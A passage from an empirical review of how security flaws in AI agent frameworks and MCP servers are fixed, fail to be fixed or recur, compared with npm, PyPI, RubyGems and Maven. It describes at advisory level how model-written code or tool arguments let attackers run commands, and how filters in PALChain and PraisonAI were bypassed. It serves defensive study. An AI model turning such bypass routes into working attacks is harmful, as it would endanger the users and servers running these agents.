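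Between 30 and 65 per cent of the addresses had disappeared. Their owners may have shut the servers down, put them behind a firewall or moved them to another address, so the researchers may have missed some upgrades. But for each vulnerability, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses had appeared with versions that were already out of date. An old version doesn't prove that an attacker could get in, since that also depends on the server's settings.

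Agent developers may be quicker to update than people who leave a model server open to the internet. Those people are probably less careful than most, and developers who use LangChain may update it as part of maintaining their own program.

A fix in a framework reaches users of an agent application only when the application's developer adopts the new version. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that 75.8 per cent of the language model projects in its sample that listed their dependencies included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Some of these projects may never use the faulty part of the package. But avoiding vulnerable versions takes deliberate effort, because for packages with reported vulnerabilities, a median of 87.5 per cent of versions were affected.

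## How often do fixes fail or old flaws return?

In the three studies that checked, 8 to 27 per cent of attempted security fixes left the flaw exploitable. No published study of agent or MCP projects seems to have measured how often a flaw returns after a successful fix.

### What counts as a failed fix?

Suppose an agent's file-reading tool can open files outside the folder the user chose. After a developer releases a fix, four things can still go wrong.

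| Outcome | Example | Regression? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | The new check misses some paths, so the tool can still leave the folder | No |
| Similar flaw elsewhere | The file-writing tool, which nobody changed, lacks the same check | No |
| Returning flaw | A developer rewrites the reading tool a year later and drops the check | Yes |
| New fault | The check works, but the tool can no longer open some permitted files | Yes |

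A regression is the return of a flaw that had been fully fixed, so an incomplete fix doesn't count as one. Maintainers also need different precautions for the two problems. An automated test that repeats the reported attack on every release will catch a returning flaw, but it will miss an incomplete fix if the attack still works by a route the test doesn't try.

Whether a fix was incomplete or a similar flaw exists elsewhere depends on what the maintainers set out to repair. If they repaired the reading tool but the agent can still leave its folder through the writing tool, the fix was incomplete only if they had announced that the agent could no longer leave its folder. If they announced only a repair to the reading tool, the writing tool has a separate flaw.

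### How many fixes left the flaw open?

Shen and colleagues examined 159 vulnerabilities that developers of popular agent projects had tried to fix. They judged that 43 (27 per cent) were still exploitable, 104 were not, and the other 12 were safe only if users configured the software correctly. For MCP servers, Shi and colleagues found that 4 of 41 repaired vulnerabilities (9.8 per cent) were still exploitable.

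Both figures describe flaws that remained after the repair, so neither is a regression rate. To measure regressions, the researchers would have had to check whether successful repairs still worked in later releases.

Part of the gap between 27 and 9.8 per cent comes from what counts as a repair. In 17 of the 43 failures, the developers had only issued a warning or moved the code to a package marked experimental. None of the 41 MCP repairs was of this kind. Without those 17 cases, the failure rate for agent projects is 26 of 142, or 18 per cent.

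Fixes also failed more often for flaws in which the program passed the model's output to a tool without adequate checks. These flaws account for 24 of the 43 failures. Shen and colleagues' dataset has 52 of them, so at least 46 per cent of attempts to repair them failed, and more if developers did not try to repair all 52. For the remaining flaws, at most 18 per cent of attempts failed (19 of at least 107).

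A model also fills in the arguments of an MCP tool, but these are often narrow, such as a file name or a web address, which is easier to check than a whole program or database command. That may be why more of the MCP fixes held.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. With only 41 repairs, the true failure rate for MCP servers could plausibly be from 4 to 23 per cent. People have also had less time to find ways around repairs to MCP servers, so some that look sound may not be.

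For example, the developers of Markdownify, the file-conversion server described earlier, restricted which web addresses it would fetch. A user then pointed out that the new check was minimal and had the same gaps as the project it came from. Shi and colleagues therefore call such changes mitigations rather than fixes.

### How many new vulnerabilities do failed fixes cause?

Wang and colleagues studied 529 vulnerabilities across the language model supply chain and found fixes for 300. They judged 24 of these fixes (8 per cent) ineffective and linked them to 34 later vulnerabilities.

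| Type of flaw | Ineffective fixes | Later vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal and related file flaws | 11 | 16 |
| Injection | 6 | 9 |
| Outside control over other resources, such as web addresses | 4 | 6 |
| Authorisation | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 34 |

About 6 per cent of the 529 vulnerabilities were recorded because an earlier fix failed. One ineffective fix, for a flaw involving unchecked model output, led to four more.

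The researchers' examples of "recurring" vulnerabilities come from incomplete fixes rather than regressions. MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects, had a path check that attackers could bypass to delete files outside the permitted folder. Its developers changed how the check interpreted encoded paths, but it still misread some of them, which left a second vulnerability. In LlamaIndex, developers tried to make model-written code safe by rejecting certain patterns, but attackers could write harmful code without those patterns.

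The 8 per cent figure is probably an underestimate. Every ineffective fix counted seems to have led to at least one further recorded vulnerability, so unreported bad fixes would be left out. The sample is also mostly software other than agent frameworks.

Wang and colleagues also set out to study the side effects of patches, and they list unintended side effects among the common pitfalls. They give no count, so their study doesn't show how often a security fix breaks something else.

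### PALChain: filter after filter

PALChain is a LangChain component that solves math and logic problems by having a model write a Python program and then running it. At first it ran whatever the model wrote, so anyone who could influence the model could run commands on the server. Researchers reported this flaw as CVE-2023-36258.

LangChain's developers added a filter that rejected programs containing certain imports and functions. Researchers soon found a way past it, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (October 2023). The developers added more items to the forbidden list, but researchers got past that version too, as recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (February 2024). The developers then extended the list again.

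By then the developers had doubts about the whole approach of filtering out dangerous code. According to Shen and colleagues, one developer renamed a proposed change with the comment "I don't think we can claim that it fixes arbitrary code execution". The developer explained that a filter that blocks dangerous code can never guarantee safety, unlike one that allows only code known to be safe. But PALChain would be much less useful if it could run only a short list of approved operations.

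As a compromise, LangChain put PALChain in a separate package for experimental code to warn users that it wasn't ready for production. Shen and colleagues present this as the outcome of the failed filters. The move probably came before some of those failures, because GitLab's October 2023 record already lists PALChain in the experimental package, four months before the third vulnerability. The developers still had to keep repairing the filter after the move.

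This history contains three CVE numbers and no regression, because the original problem never went away.

### PraisonAI: a missed path, then two more

In PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, the developers chose a sound filter but did not apply it everywhere.

PraisonAI automatically loaded a file of tools from its working folder, and a malicious one would run immediately, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026). The developers changed two parts of the program to load the file only if the operator had turned on a setting, but a third part could load it without that check. This gap became a separate vulnerability, OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026), on 8 May.

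The next repair was also incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) describes two more places where PraisonAI loaded code without checking the setting. The table combines these records with the list of earlier fixes in GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026).

| Vulnerability | Recorded fix | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40156 | 4.5.128 | Automatic loading in one component |
| CVE-2026-40287 | 4.5.139 | Added the setting to that component and one other |
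| CVE-2026-44334 | 4.6.32 | Applied the setting to a third component |
| CVE-2026-47398 | 4.6.40 | Protected two more loading functions |

Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested several of these versions with harmless files. In version 4.6.31, the originally reported route was closed, but the same kind of file still loaded through the third component. A test that only repeated the original attack would have missed this. Both routes were closed in 4.6.32.

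Each of Garware's tests also included an action that the software should allow. Without this check, PraisonAI would have looked secure if an installation error, for example, had stopped it from loading any tools. When the permitted action failed, Garware recorded the result as inconclusive.

The tests also exposed mistakes in the records. The advisory lists 4.5.139 as the version that fixed CVE-2026-40287, but Garware found the check first appeared in 4.5.140. The CVE record for a path traversal flaw in CrewAI names no fixed version, so outside databases treated every release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe. Garware found the flaw still present in 1.11.0 and fixed in 1.11.1. Users who relied on those databases could have installed a vulnerable version thinking it was fixed.

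Garware chose the cases by hand, and PraisonAI is the only one where the fix missed a second route, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. Garware also called PraisonAI's loading functions directly rather than reproducing a full attack over a network.

Another of Garware's cases shows why a new vulnerability in repaired code isn't always a failed fix. Langroid, an agent framework, evaluates expressions written by a model. Its developers had repaired the default mode, which restricts what an expression can do. A later advisory concerned a "trusted" mode that the earlier fixes were never meant to cover, so Garware did not count those fixes as incomplete.

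### Which kinds of repair hold?

Shi and colleagues adopted Shen and colleagues' categories of repair, so the two datasets are fairly easy to compare.

| Repair | Agent projects | MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or checking input | 93 | 17 |
| Replacing the code with a safer design | 34 | 19 |
| Warning users | 25 | 0 |
| Removing the feature | 13 | 3 |
| Moving the code to an experimental package | 12 | 0 |
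| Isolation, for example in a container | 2 | 2 |

The numbers for agent projects add up to more than 159 because developers sometimes combined methods. They used filtering in 58 per cent of repairs, probably because adding a few checks takes much less work than redesigning. MCP developers chose a safer design in 46 per cent of repairs, compared with 21 per cent in agent projects.

Filtering was involved in 24 of the 43 failed repairs in agent projects. That is 26 per cent of the 93 repairs that used filtering, about the same as the failure rate for all repairs. But filtering looks worse when compared with repairs that relied on a safer design, removal or isolation without a filter. Only 2 of those failed, out of at most 49. The remaining 17 failed repairs consisted only of a warning or a move.

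PALChain, like LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL feature, exists to run what a model writes, so its developers couldn't simply have chosen a safer design that removed that ability. Some of the difference in failure rates must come from how hard the flaws are to fix rather than from the quality of the repairs.

A filter that accepts only files inside one folder can cover every case, but a list of dangerous commands almost always misses some. OpenClaw's command rules, described earlier, had 77 advisories by mid-April.

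Two repairs in each dataset are too few to judge how well isolation works. OpenClaw, which relied on Docker's settings for isolation, shows that the details of the setup matter a great deal. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, the April edition of Suwansathit and colleagues' study, assigns 39 advisories to its sandbox, 16 of them high or critical. Shen and colleagues add that there is no agreement on how much a container should allow, such as whether code inside it may use the internet.

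Removing a feature is the surest way to remove its flaws, but users lose the feature. Warnings are the weakest fix, though they can still help when a tool is dangerous by design.

### Can AI write these repairs?

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model (*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*). They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in AI software, and five researchers read the records to select 41 flaws of this kind and, for comparison, 75 from the same kind of software that do not involve a model in this way.

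The researchers paired five repair programs with four models, making 20 combinations. For each flaw, a combination received a description but no information about the real fix, and had one attempt at a repair. A repair counted as successful only if the software still built correctly, blocked several variants of the attack and passed tests of its normal functions. Two of the repair programs work only with Python, so they attempted 35 of the 41 flaws.

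On average, the combinations of model and program repaired 25.8 per cent of the flaws that involve a model and 36.6 per cent of the others. Results varied widely between models. On the flaws involving a model, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 10 per cent, while GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 36 per cent. The best combination, GPT-5.2-Codex with a program called OpenHands, repaired 22 of the 41. Newer models would probably do better, so the 25.8 per cent average is a poor guide to what AI can repair now.

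Repairs succeeded less often when the flaw involved a model, but this gap is uncertain. Without any adjustment, the odds of success were 42 per cent lower for these flaws than for others, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 65 per cent lower. After the researchers adjusted for all their other factors together, including programming language and severity, the odds were 22 per cent lower, but they give no interval for that figure. The real fixes were also longer for flaws that involve a model, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14, so these flaws may just need more work.

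The failures resemble those of human developers. Of 571 unsuccessful attempts, 219 (38 per cent) kept the software working but still allowed at least one form of the attack. Another 120 (21 per cent) blocked the attacks but broke legitimate functionality.

One of the flaws was in a LlamaIndex feature that runs database commands written by a model. The AI repair rejected any command containing certain words, so it also rejected harmless commands that used one of those words as a name. LlamaIndex's developers had instead used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous actions, however the model phrased the command.

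In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program, a model's reply could include a script that ran in the user's browser. The AI repair cleaned replies at one point in the program, but some messages reached the screen by another route. As in PraisonAI, the check was sound but did not cover every path. The developers' fix cleaned every message just before display.

The experiment can't show whether AI repairs are better or worse than human ones. The researchers kept an attack test only if the developers' real fix blocked it, so those fixes passed by definition. Maintainers would also review an AI repair before accepting it, and could ask for a second attempt.

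### Has anyone measured a regression rate?

In an experiment, AI repairs broke a legitimate function in 120 of the 772 attempts to fix flaws that involve a model. That figure, about 16 per cent, is the closest thing to a measured regression rate. But no project released these repairs, so it doesn't show how often the fixes that users install break something.

Studies of ordinary bugs don't show how often fixes fail or old flaws return either. *SelfHeal* (2026) classifies fixes for bugs in agents by what the developers changed, and finds that only 5 to 7 per cent required a change to a prompt. This is useful for deciding where to look for a repair, but it doesn't show whether the fixes lasted.

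To measure how often flaws return, researchers would need a list of confirmed fixes and, for each fix, the exact code change and a test that fails before the change and passes after it. They would then run these tests on every later release. To find new faults caused by the fixes, they would also need to test normal functions before and after each change.

The result should take account of how long the researchers followed each fix, because an older fix has had more time to come undone:

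return rate = number of flaws that returned / total years of follow-up

If researchers follow 50 fixes for one year and another 50 for three years, they have 200 years of follow-up in total. If six flaws return in that time, the rate is 3 returns per 100 fixes per year. Dividing the six returns by the 100 fixes gives 6 per cent, but that figure would rise with longer follow-up.

Much of the data needed to answer this question is missing. Zhang, Li and colleagues could not recover the code change for more than a fifth of OpenClaw's advisories. In the study of 409 framework bugs, only 44 per cent of the fixes came with a test. Studying only those fixes would underestimate how often fixes fail or old flaws return, because fixes with tests are probably the least likely to have these problems. Garware's findings also show that researchers need to check the fixed version listed in an advisory before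 relying on it.

Ma and colleagues have already built much of what a first estimate would need, including attack tests and function tests for 116 vulnerabilities. The real fix for each vulnerability passes all of its tests. Someone could run the same tests on each project's later releases. Some would fail only because developers had renamed or reorganised the code, so each test would need a check like Garware's to confirm that permitted actions still work.

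## How do the findings compare with earlier software ecosystems?

Most of the gap in fix times between older open-source packages and popular agent projects disappears when both are measured from the same starting point. A typical vulnerability in the older packages lasts more than four years before a fix, while the typical fix in the agent projects takes 11 days, but these figures count from different starting points.

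Most of the older evidence comes from package registries, where developers publish code for others to reuse: npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, RubyGems for Ruby and Maven for Java. Agent frameworks and MCP servers are often published on PyPI or npm too, but make up a small part of either registry.

### Are the kinds of vulnerability different?

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) provides the widest baseline. They combined GitHub's reviewed advisories with the database of Snyk, a security company, and removed duplicates. That left 31,267 reports from 2017 to January 2025, covering 14,675 packages in ten programming languages. On average, seven weakness types (CWEs) account for more than half of an ecosystem's reports.

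Nearly half of the npm reports and about a seventh of the PyPI reports concern malicious packages, meaning those published as attacks. The table leaves these out because the agent studies count mistakes in legitimate software. Its PyPI and npm columns use counts from Akhavani and colleagues, and the other two use counts from Shen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues.

| Type | PyPI | npm | Popular agent projects | MCP servers |
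|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 3% | 3% | 22% | 4% |
| Command injection | 3% | 9% | 3% | 51% |
| Path traversal | 6% | 13% | 18% | 17% |
| Cross-site scripting | 10% | 14% | 9% | 0% |
| Server-side request forgery | 2% | 1% | 9% | 6% |
| SQL injection | 2% | 1% | 7% | 4% |

The measures are only partly comparable. Akhavani and colleagues used the labels in the advisories, whereas Shen and colleagues relabelled their records by hand. Shifat and colleagues also used GitHub's labels, so their data are a closer match. Code injection accounts for 8 per cent of their advisories for software related to language models, which is more than twice the share on PyPI but well below the sixfold difference in the table.

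A second PyPI study, *Empirical Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Python Packages* (Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, 2023), used Snyk's categories for 1,396 reports. "Arbitrary code execution" and "remote code execution" together make up 10 per cent. These categories describe what an attacker can achieve, so they should also include some flaws that Shen and colleagues would classify differently. Even so, their share is less than half of the 22 per cent for code injection in agent projects.

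Path traversal is less distinctive. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) found it in 331 of 1,708 npm reports (19 per cent), again leaving out malicious packages. That share is slightly higher than in agent projects or MCP servers.

Command injection is so much more common in MCP servers than in either baseline that differences in labelling can't plausibly explain the gap. The gap probably reflects what the servers do more than how careful their developers are, since many MCP servers exist to run commands, while most packages in a general registry never run one. Older developer tools that wrap command-line programs would be a fairer baseline, and they might have the same problem.

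### Do maintainers leave more flaws unfixed?

The share of vulnerabilities without a known fix depends heavily on which packages the researchers include. In Zerouali and colleagues' full dataset, 1,058 of 2,118 npm vulnerabilities (50 per cent) had no known fix, compared with 117 of 668 (18 per cent) for RubyGems. Many of the unfixed npm cases were malicious packages, which the registry usually removes instead of repairing, and others were in unmaintained packages.

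The researchers then kept only vulnerabilities disclosed in the previous three years, in packages updated in the previous two, and dropped the malicious packages. Of the vulnerabilities that remained, 128 of 693 in npm (18 per cent) and 9 of 143 in RubyGems (6 per cent) were unfixed.

A newer npm study, *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), started from about 1.08 million packages and found roughly 1,500 vulnerabilities in their dependencies. About 7 per cent of these had no fix. In PyPI, about 2.5 per cent of vulnerabilities were never fixed, based on Alfadel and colleagues' percentages.

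| Records | Unfixed |
|---|---|
| PyPI (Alfadel and colleagues) | about 2.5% |
| RubyGems, recent flaws in active packages (Zerouali and colleagues) | 6% |
| npm dependencies (Robinson and colleagues) | 7% |
| npm, recent flaws in active packages (Zerouali and colleagues) | 18% |
| Advisories for software related to language models (Shifat and colleagues) | 20% |
| MCP servers (Shi and colleagues) | 23% |
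| Popular agent projects (Shen and colleagues) | 28% |

The best comparison for agent software is the npm sample of recent flaws in active packages, because agent projects are young and most of those studied are active. The shares for MCP servers and for advisories related to language models are not clearly higher than the share in that sample. The MCP study covered only 53 vulnerabilities, so the true share for MCP servers could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 36 per cent. The 28 per cent for agent projects is higher, but Shen and colleagues also counted public issues, including reports that developers disputed.

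The gap with PyPI is harder to judge. Alfadel and colleagues' reports go back to 2006, which gave developers years to fix many of the flaws, whereas Shifat and colleagues' oldest advisories were about a year old. A fair test would compare the share of flaws still unfixed at a set time after the report, such as one year, but none of these studies gives that figure for both groups.

### How does survival analysis handle unfixed flaws?

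Leaving out unfixed flaws makes repairs look faster than they are. Zerouali, Robinson, Alfadel and their colleagues avoid this with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An unfixed flaw counts as "not fixed yet" for as long as the researchers observe it, then drops out of the calculation.

Suppose researchers follow six flaws. Maintainers fix three of them, after 2, 5 and 12 months. The other three are still open when observation ends, at 3, 8 and 20 months.

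| Month | Open and under observation | Fixed | Estimated share still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

The estimated median is 12 months, the first point at which the unfixed share is half or less. The median for the three fixed flaws alone would be 5 months. Robinson and colleagues give the general formula, known as the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

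S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), for every fix time tᵢ up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of flaws still unfixed at time t, dᵢ is the number fixed at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still open and under observation just before tᵢ.

The method assumes that flaws which drop out of the data early would have been fixed at the same pace as the rest, which is too optimistic if their maintainers have already refused to fix them. It also excludes undiscovered flaws.

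### How long do flaws last in older packages?

The following studies all start at the first affected release but differ in how they treat unfixed flaws. *Chasing the Clock* (Rabbi, Champa and colleagues, 2025) covers Maven.

| Registry and study | First affected release to fix | Unfixed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| npm (Zerouali and colleagues) | Median 55 months | Kept in the estimate |
| npm (Robinson and colleagues) | Median 59 months | Kept in the estimate |
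| RubyGems (Zerouali and colleagues) | Median 94 months | Kept in the estimate |
| Maven (Rabbi and colleagues) | Mean 1,433 days (critical) to 1,662 days (low severity) | Averaged separately |
| Eight registries (Akhavani and colleagues) | Mean 847 days (Rust) to 1,473 days (RubyGems) | Left out |

The two npm medians agree well, even though the teams used different databases and worked several years apart. The Maven averages, about 47 to 55 months, are too low for flaws as a whole because Rabbi and colleagues removed extreme values and averaged unfixed flaws separately. For critical flaws, the 552 fixed entries averaged 1,433 days, and the 75 unfixed ones had already lasted 3,844 days on average. The combined average is at least 1,721 days.

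All of these figures are probably measured from too early a date. An advisory often lists every version before the fix as affected because nobody has worked out which version introduced the flaw. Alfadel and colleagues give the example of pillow, a Python image library. Its advisory covers everything before version 6.2.2, so they date the flaw to version 1.0.0, a span of 68 releases. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2020) warns that this method tends to overstate how long flaws last, since developers often introduce them much closer to the fix.

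### Why can't we compare 55 months with 11 days?

The 55-month figure for npm is measured from the release of the faulty code, and the 11-day figure for agent projects from when the maintainers learn about the flaw. The same flaw could fit both figures if it went unnoticed for 55 months and was fixed 11 days after someone reported it.

Most of the longer interval is time before discovery. On PyPI, half of the flaws took at least 39 months to discover, and the median time from discovery to fix was two months. GitHub reports a similar pattern across six registries, with 218 weeks before disclosure and 4.4 weeks from disclosure to fix. The ratio of 55 months to 11 days, about 150, would therefore mostly reflect how long people took to notice the flaws in npm packages, rather than how much faster agent developers fix them.

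Even if researchers measured both from introduction, the age of the software would limit the comparison. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from November 2024, so by 5 December 2026 no flaw in MCP code could be much more than 24 months old, and none could reach 55 months before June 2029. OpenClaw was released in November 2025, so the limit for its flaws is about 13 months.

The path flaw in mcp-server-git lasted up to 392 days (about 13 months), which is about a quarter of the npm median. But the flaw may have been there since the server's first release, and no MCP flaw could yet have lasted twice that long.

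The records for young software also include only the flaws that people found quickly. If developers introduced 100 flaws in MCP servers on the first day, and people found 20 of them within two years and the other 80 later, a study in December 2026 would include only the 20, and their average age at discovery would be below 24 months. Survival analysis would not correct this, because the other 80 flaws would not be in the data.

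The same effect makes trends in older registries harder to interpret. Akhavani and colleagues report that the average lifespan of a vulnerability rose by 85 per cent over their study period, from 1,056 to 1,956 days, and take this as a possible sign of declining security. But the longest possible lifespan grows as a registry's oldest code ages, so some of the increase would have happened even if developers and security researchers had worked as before.

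To match for age, researchers could count only the flaws found in each older package's first 24 months. None of these studies does that, so we don't know whether flaws last longer in agent software than they did in older software at the same age.

### How do repair times compare after a report?

The time from report to fix is much easier to compare. An older study of 399 npm vulnerabilities, cited in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, found a median of 11 days, the same as the median for repaired flaws in the agent projects that Shen and colleagues studied.

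Fixes came slightly faster in Zerouali and colleagues' data. Of the npm flaws with a known fix, 37 per cent had one within a day of disclosure and 54 per cent within a week, but 18 per cent took more than 90 days, compared with 10 per cent in RubyGems. In agent projects, 26 of the 159 repaired flaws took more than 60 days, so at most 16 per cent took more than 90.

These npm figures include malicious packages, which a registry can deal with by deleting them. This may make npm look faster than if the researchers had counted only code repairs.

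Flaws in PyPI packages took longer to fix, with a median of two months from discovery. This estimate includes unfixed flaws, so it is fairer to compare it with the median for all flaws in agent projects, fixed or not, which is between 11 and 50 days. Agent projects were still faster, but Shen and colleagues chose the 50 most popular ones. On PyPI, about two-thirds of the packages that took more than a year to fix a flaw were unpopular and no longer active. The gap might well disappear if both samples contained similarly popular and active projects.

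Repaired flaws in MCP servers took a mean of 37 days to fix, close to the typical 4.4 weeks (31 days) on GitHub. But the 37 days are counted from the first public report, so the mean would be longer if counted from an earlier private report.

Akhavani and colleagues gave up on measuring the same interval across all their registries because many reports had no exact disclosure date, and in some of those that did, the fixed version had come out earlier. Public disclosure can come long after a fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* includes a close examination of 94 vulnerabilities that were publicly disclosed at least a year after their first trace in a project's records. The median time to a patch was 9 days, while the median time to public disclosure was 619 days.

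### What does "fixed after disclosure" mean?

Later papers often cite Alfadel and colleagues for the finding that 40.86 per cent of PyPI vulnerabilities were fixed only after disclosure. The original paper uses both the date someone reported a flaw (discovery) and the date it appeared in Snyk's database (publication), and either could count as disclosure.

| When the fixed version came out | Share of PyPI reports |
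|---|---|
| Before discovery | 18.82% |
| Between discovery and publication | 37.77% |
| After publication | 40.86% |

The share fixed after publication is 40.86 per cent. Snyk uses "disclosed" for an earlier date. For example, the pillow flaw was disclosed on 2 January 2020 and published on 10 January. The share fixed after disclosure in Snyk's sense is 37.77 + 40.86, or about 79 per cent.

Rabbi and colleagues write only that the flaws were fixed "post-disclosure", which leaves the date unclear. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* gives the correct date but presents two months as the median delay for the 40.86 per cent alone, when that median also covers flaws that maintainers fixed between discovery and publication.

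For npm, Robinson and colleagues found that 83 per cent of vulnerabilities had a fix before publication, compared with the 57 per cent that Alfadel and colleagues found for PyPI. The typical npm fix came 19 days before publication. Robinson and colleagues used the earliest publication date in two public databases, OSV and the US National Vulnerability Database, whereas Alfadel and colleagues used Snyk's. A database that adds flaws more slowly will make more fixes appear to come first, so the gap may not mean that npm maintainers are better at keeping flaws private until a fix is ready.

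### How long do fixes take to reach users?

Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2021) tracked how fixes to npm packages spread to the packages that depend on them. Direct dependents took a median of 164 days to adopt a fix on the package's latest release line, and 89 days for a fix on an older line that still received support. The median was 91 days for high-severity flaws and 194 days for medium-severity ones. These figures exclude dependents that never adopted the fix.

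Maintainers rarely release a security fix by itself, which is part of the problem. In a sample of 231 releases containing a fix, the median fix was 10 lines long, but the median release changed 219 lines. A developer who wants the fix must accept the other changes too, some of which may break their program. Release schedules can add to the delay. Maintainers of socket.io, a networking package, merged a fix on 27 April 2012 but didn't release it until 25 July, 89 days later.

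There is no matching figure for agent software. The Ollama study described earlier measured the share of outdated servers that had upgraded by a particular date, and most people who run such servers don't publish packages.

The share of projects with vulnerable dependencies allows a rough comparison. Zerouali and colleagues found at least one vulnerable dependency in 79 per cent of popular GitHub projects using npm and 74 per cent of those using RubyGems, close to the 75.8 per cent reported earlier for language model projects. However, the older figures include indirect dependencies, which are the packages that a project's own dependencies need. For direct dependencies alone, they fall to 47 per cent for npm and 54 per cent for RubyGems. If the language model study counted only direct dependencies, vulnerable dependencies were more common in its projects than in the npm or RubyGems projects.

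### Do fixes fail more often?

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) is the largest study of failed security fixes. It covers 4,080 fixes for 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. About 7 per cent of the fixes did not completely remove the flaw, and nearly 5 per cent harmed the software.

The 7 per cent is close to the figures for the language model supply chain (8 per cent) and MCP servers (9.8 per cent). The MCP figure comes from only 41 repairs, which is too few to show a difference.

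Repairs in popular agent projects failed much more often, at a rate of 27 per cent. But Li and Paxson counted only changes to code, so their 7 per cent is better compared with the 18 per cent failure rate among the 142 agent repairs that went beyond a warning or a move to an experimental package. The plausible range for that rate is about 13 to 26 per cent, still clearly above Li and Paxson's figure.

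The remaining gap could come partly from how closely the researchers looked. Shen and colleagues judged each repair themselves, while Li and Paxson had thousands of fixes and had to automate much of their work and check samples by hand. A closer inspection of the older fixes might find more failures. Still, more than half of the failed agent repairs were for unchecked model output, a problem that older software mostly didn't have, so I expect some of the gap would remain.

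The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has older examples of the same kinds of failure. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 kernel fixes that later needed correction. In 11 cases, the first fix left part of the flaw in place. In the other 15, it was wrong or introduced a new flaw.

The fix for CVE-2016-7097 corrected a permissions problem in several of the Linux kernel's file systems but missed tmpfs, which needed a separate fix, CVE-2017-5551. PraisonAI's developers made much the same mistake when they protected some of the places where their program loaded code but not others. Liu and colleagues also describe developers who fixed the symptom of a crash without understanding its cause, and others who understood the cause but made a new mistake in the repair.

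Most of the kernel's incomplete fixes were found within 50 to 200 days, though one spelling mistake in a fix went unnoticed for 1,564 days. The researchers found their cases mainly by searching vulnerability records for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect". This search would miss failed fixes that nobody described in those words, so the 26 cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

Liu and colleagues also write that incomplete fixes make up 12 per cent of all security fixes, citing Li and Paxson. They seem to have added together the 7 per cent of fixes that left a flaw open and the 5 per cent that harmed the software. Their definition allows this because it includes fixes that introduce new flaws. But the 12 per cent shouldn't be compared with the 18 per cent for agent projects, because Shen and colleagues counted only repairs that left the original flaw exploitable.

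Fixes for flaws that involve a model may also be larger. In Ma and colleagues' sample of only 41 flaws, the median fix changed 43 lines, more than four times the 10 lines that Chinthanet and colleagues found for npm.

### Which differences survive matching?

Severity explains little of the difference in repair times. Neither npm study confirmed a link between severity and time to fix, and Alfadel and colleagues found none for PyPI. In Maven, critical flaws lasted 229 days less on average than low-severity ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the low-severity group had only 116 fixed flaws and their lifespans varied widely.

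Flaws in agent software are not clearly more severe either. In Robinson and colleagues' npm data, 68 per cent of flaws are rated high or critical, compared with 74 per cent in popular agent projects and about 65 per cent in advisories related to language models. The share for MCP is 87.5 per cent, but that figure comes from only 24 records. PyPI's share was much lower, at about 30 per cent, but Snyk's staff assigned those ratings, so their scoring may explain part of the gap.

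Project activity probably matters more. Rabbi and colleagues found that Maven libraries with frequent releases tended to fix flaws sooner, although the link was weak. Popular libraries took slightly longer. (The opposite claim in the paper's conclusion is an error.) Agent projects often release new versions quickly, so comparing them with the average older package may make them look better than they should.

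There is no good evidence that maintainers of agent frameworks fix reported flaws faster or slower than npm maintainers when repair time is measured from the same starting point. The share of flaws left unfixed is also similar when the npm packages are recent and active. Nobody has yet compared how long flaws last in projects of similar age.

Of the differences from earlier ecosystems, the high share of injection flaws in agent projects has the strongest support. It appears in several datasets and persists when the labels come from the same source, and neither project age nor severity obviously explains it. The higher failure rate of repairs in popular agent projects also holds under a stricter definition of a repair. However, that finding relies on one team's judgement of 142 repairs, and nobody has compared these projects with projects from earlier ecosystems at a similar age, or compared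 flaws of similar severity.
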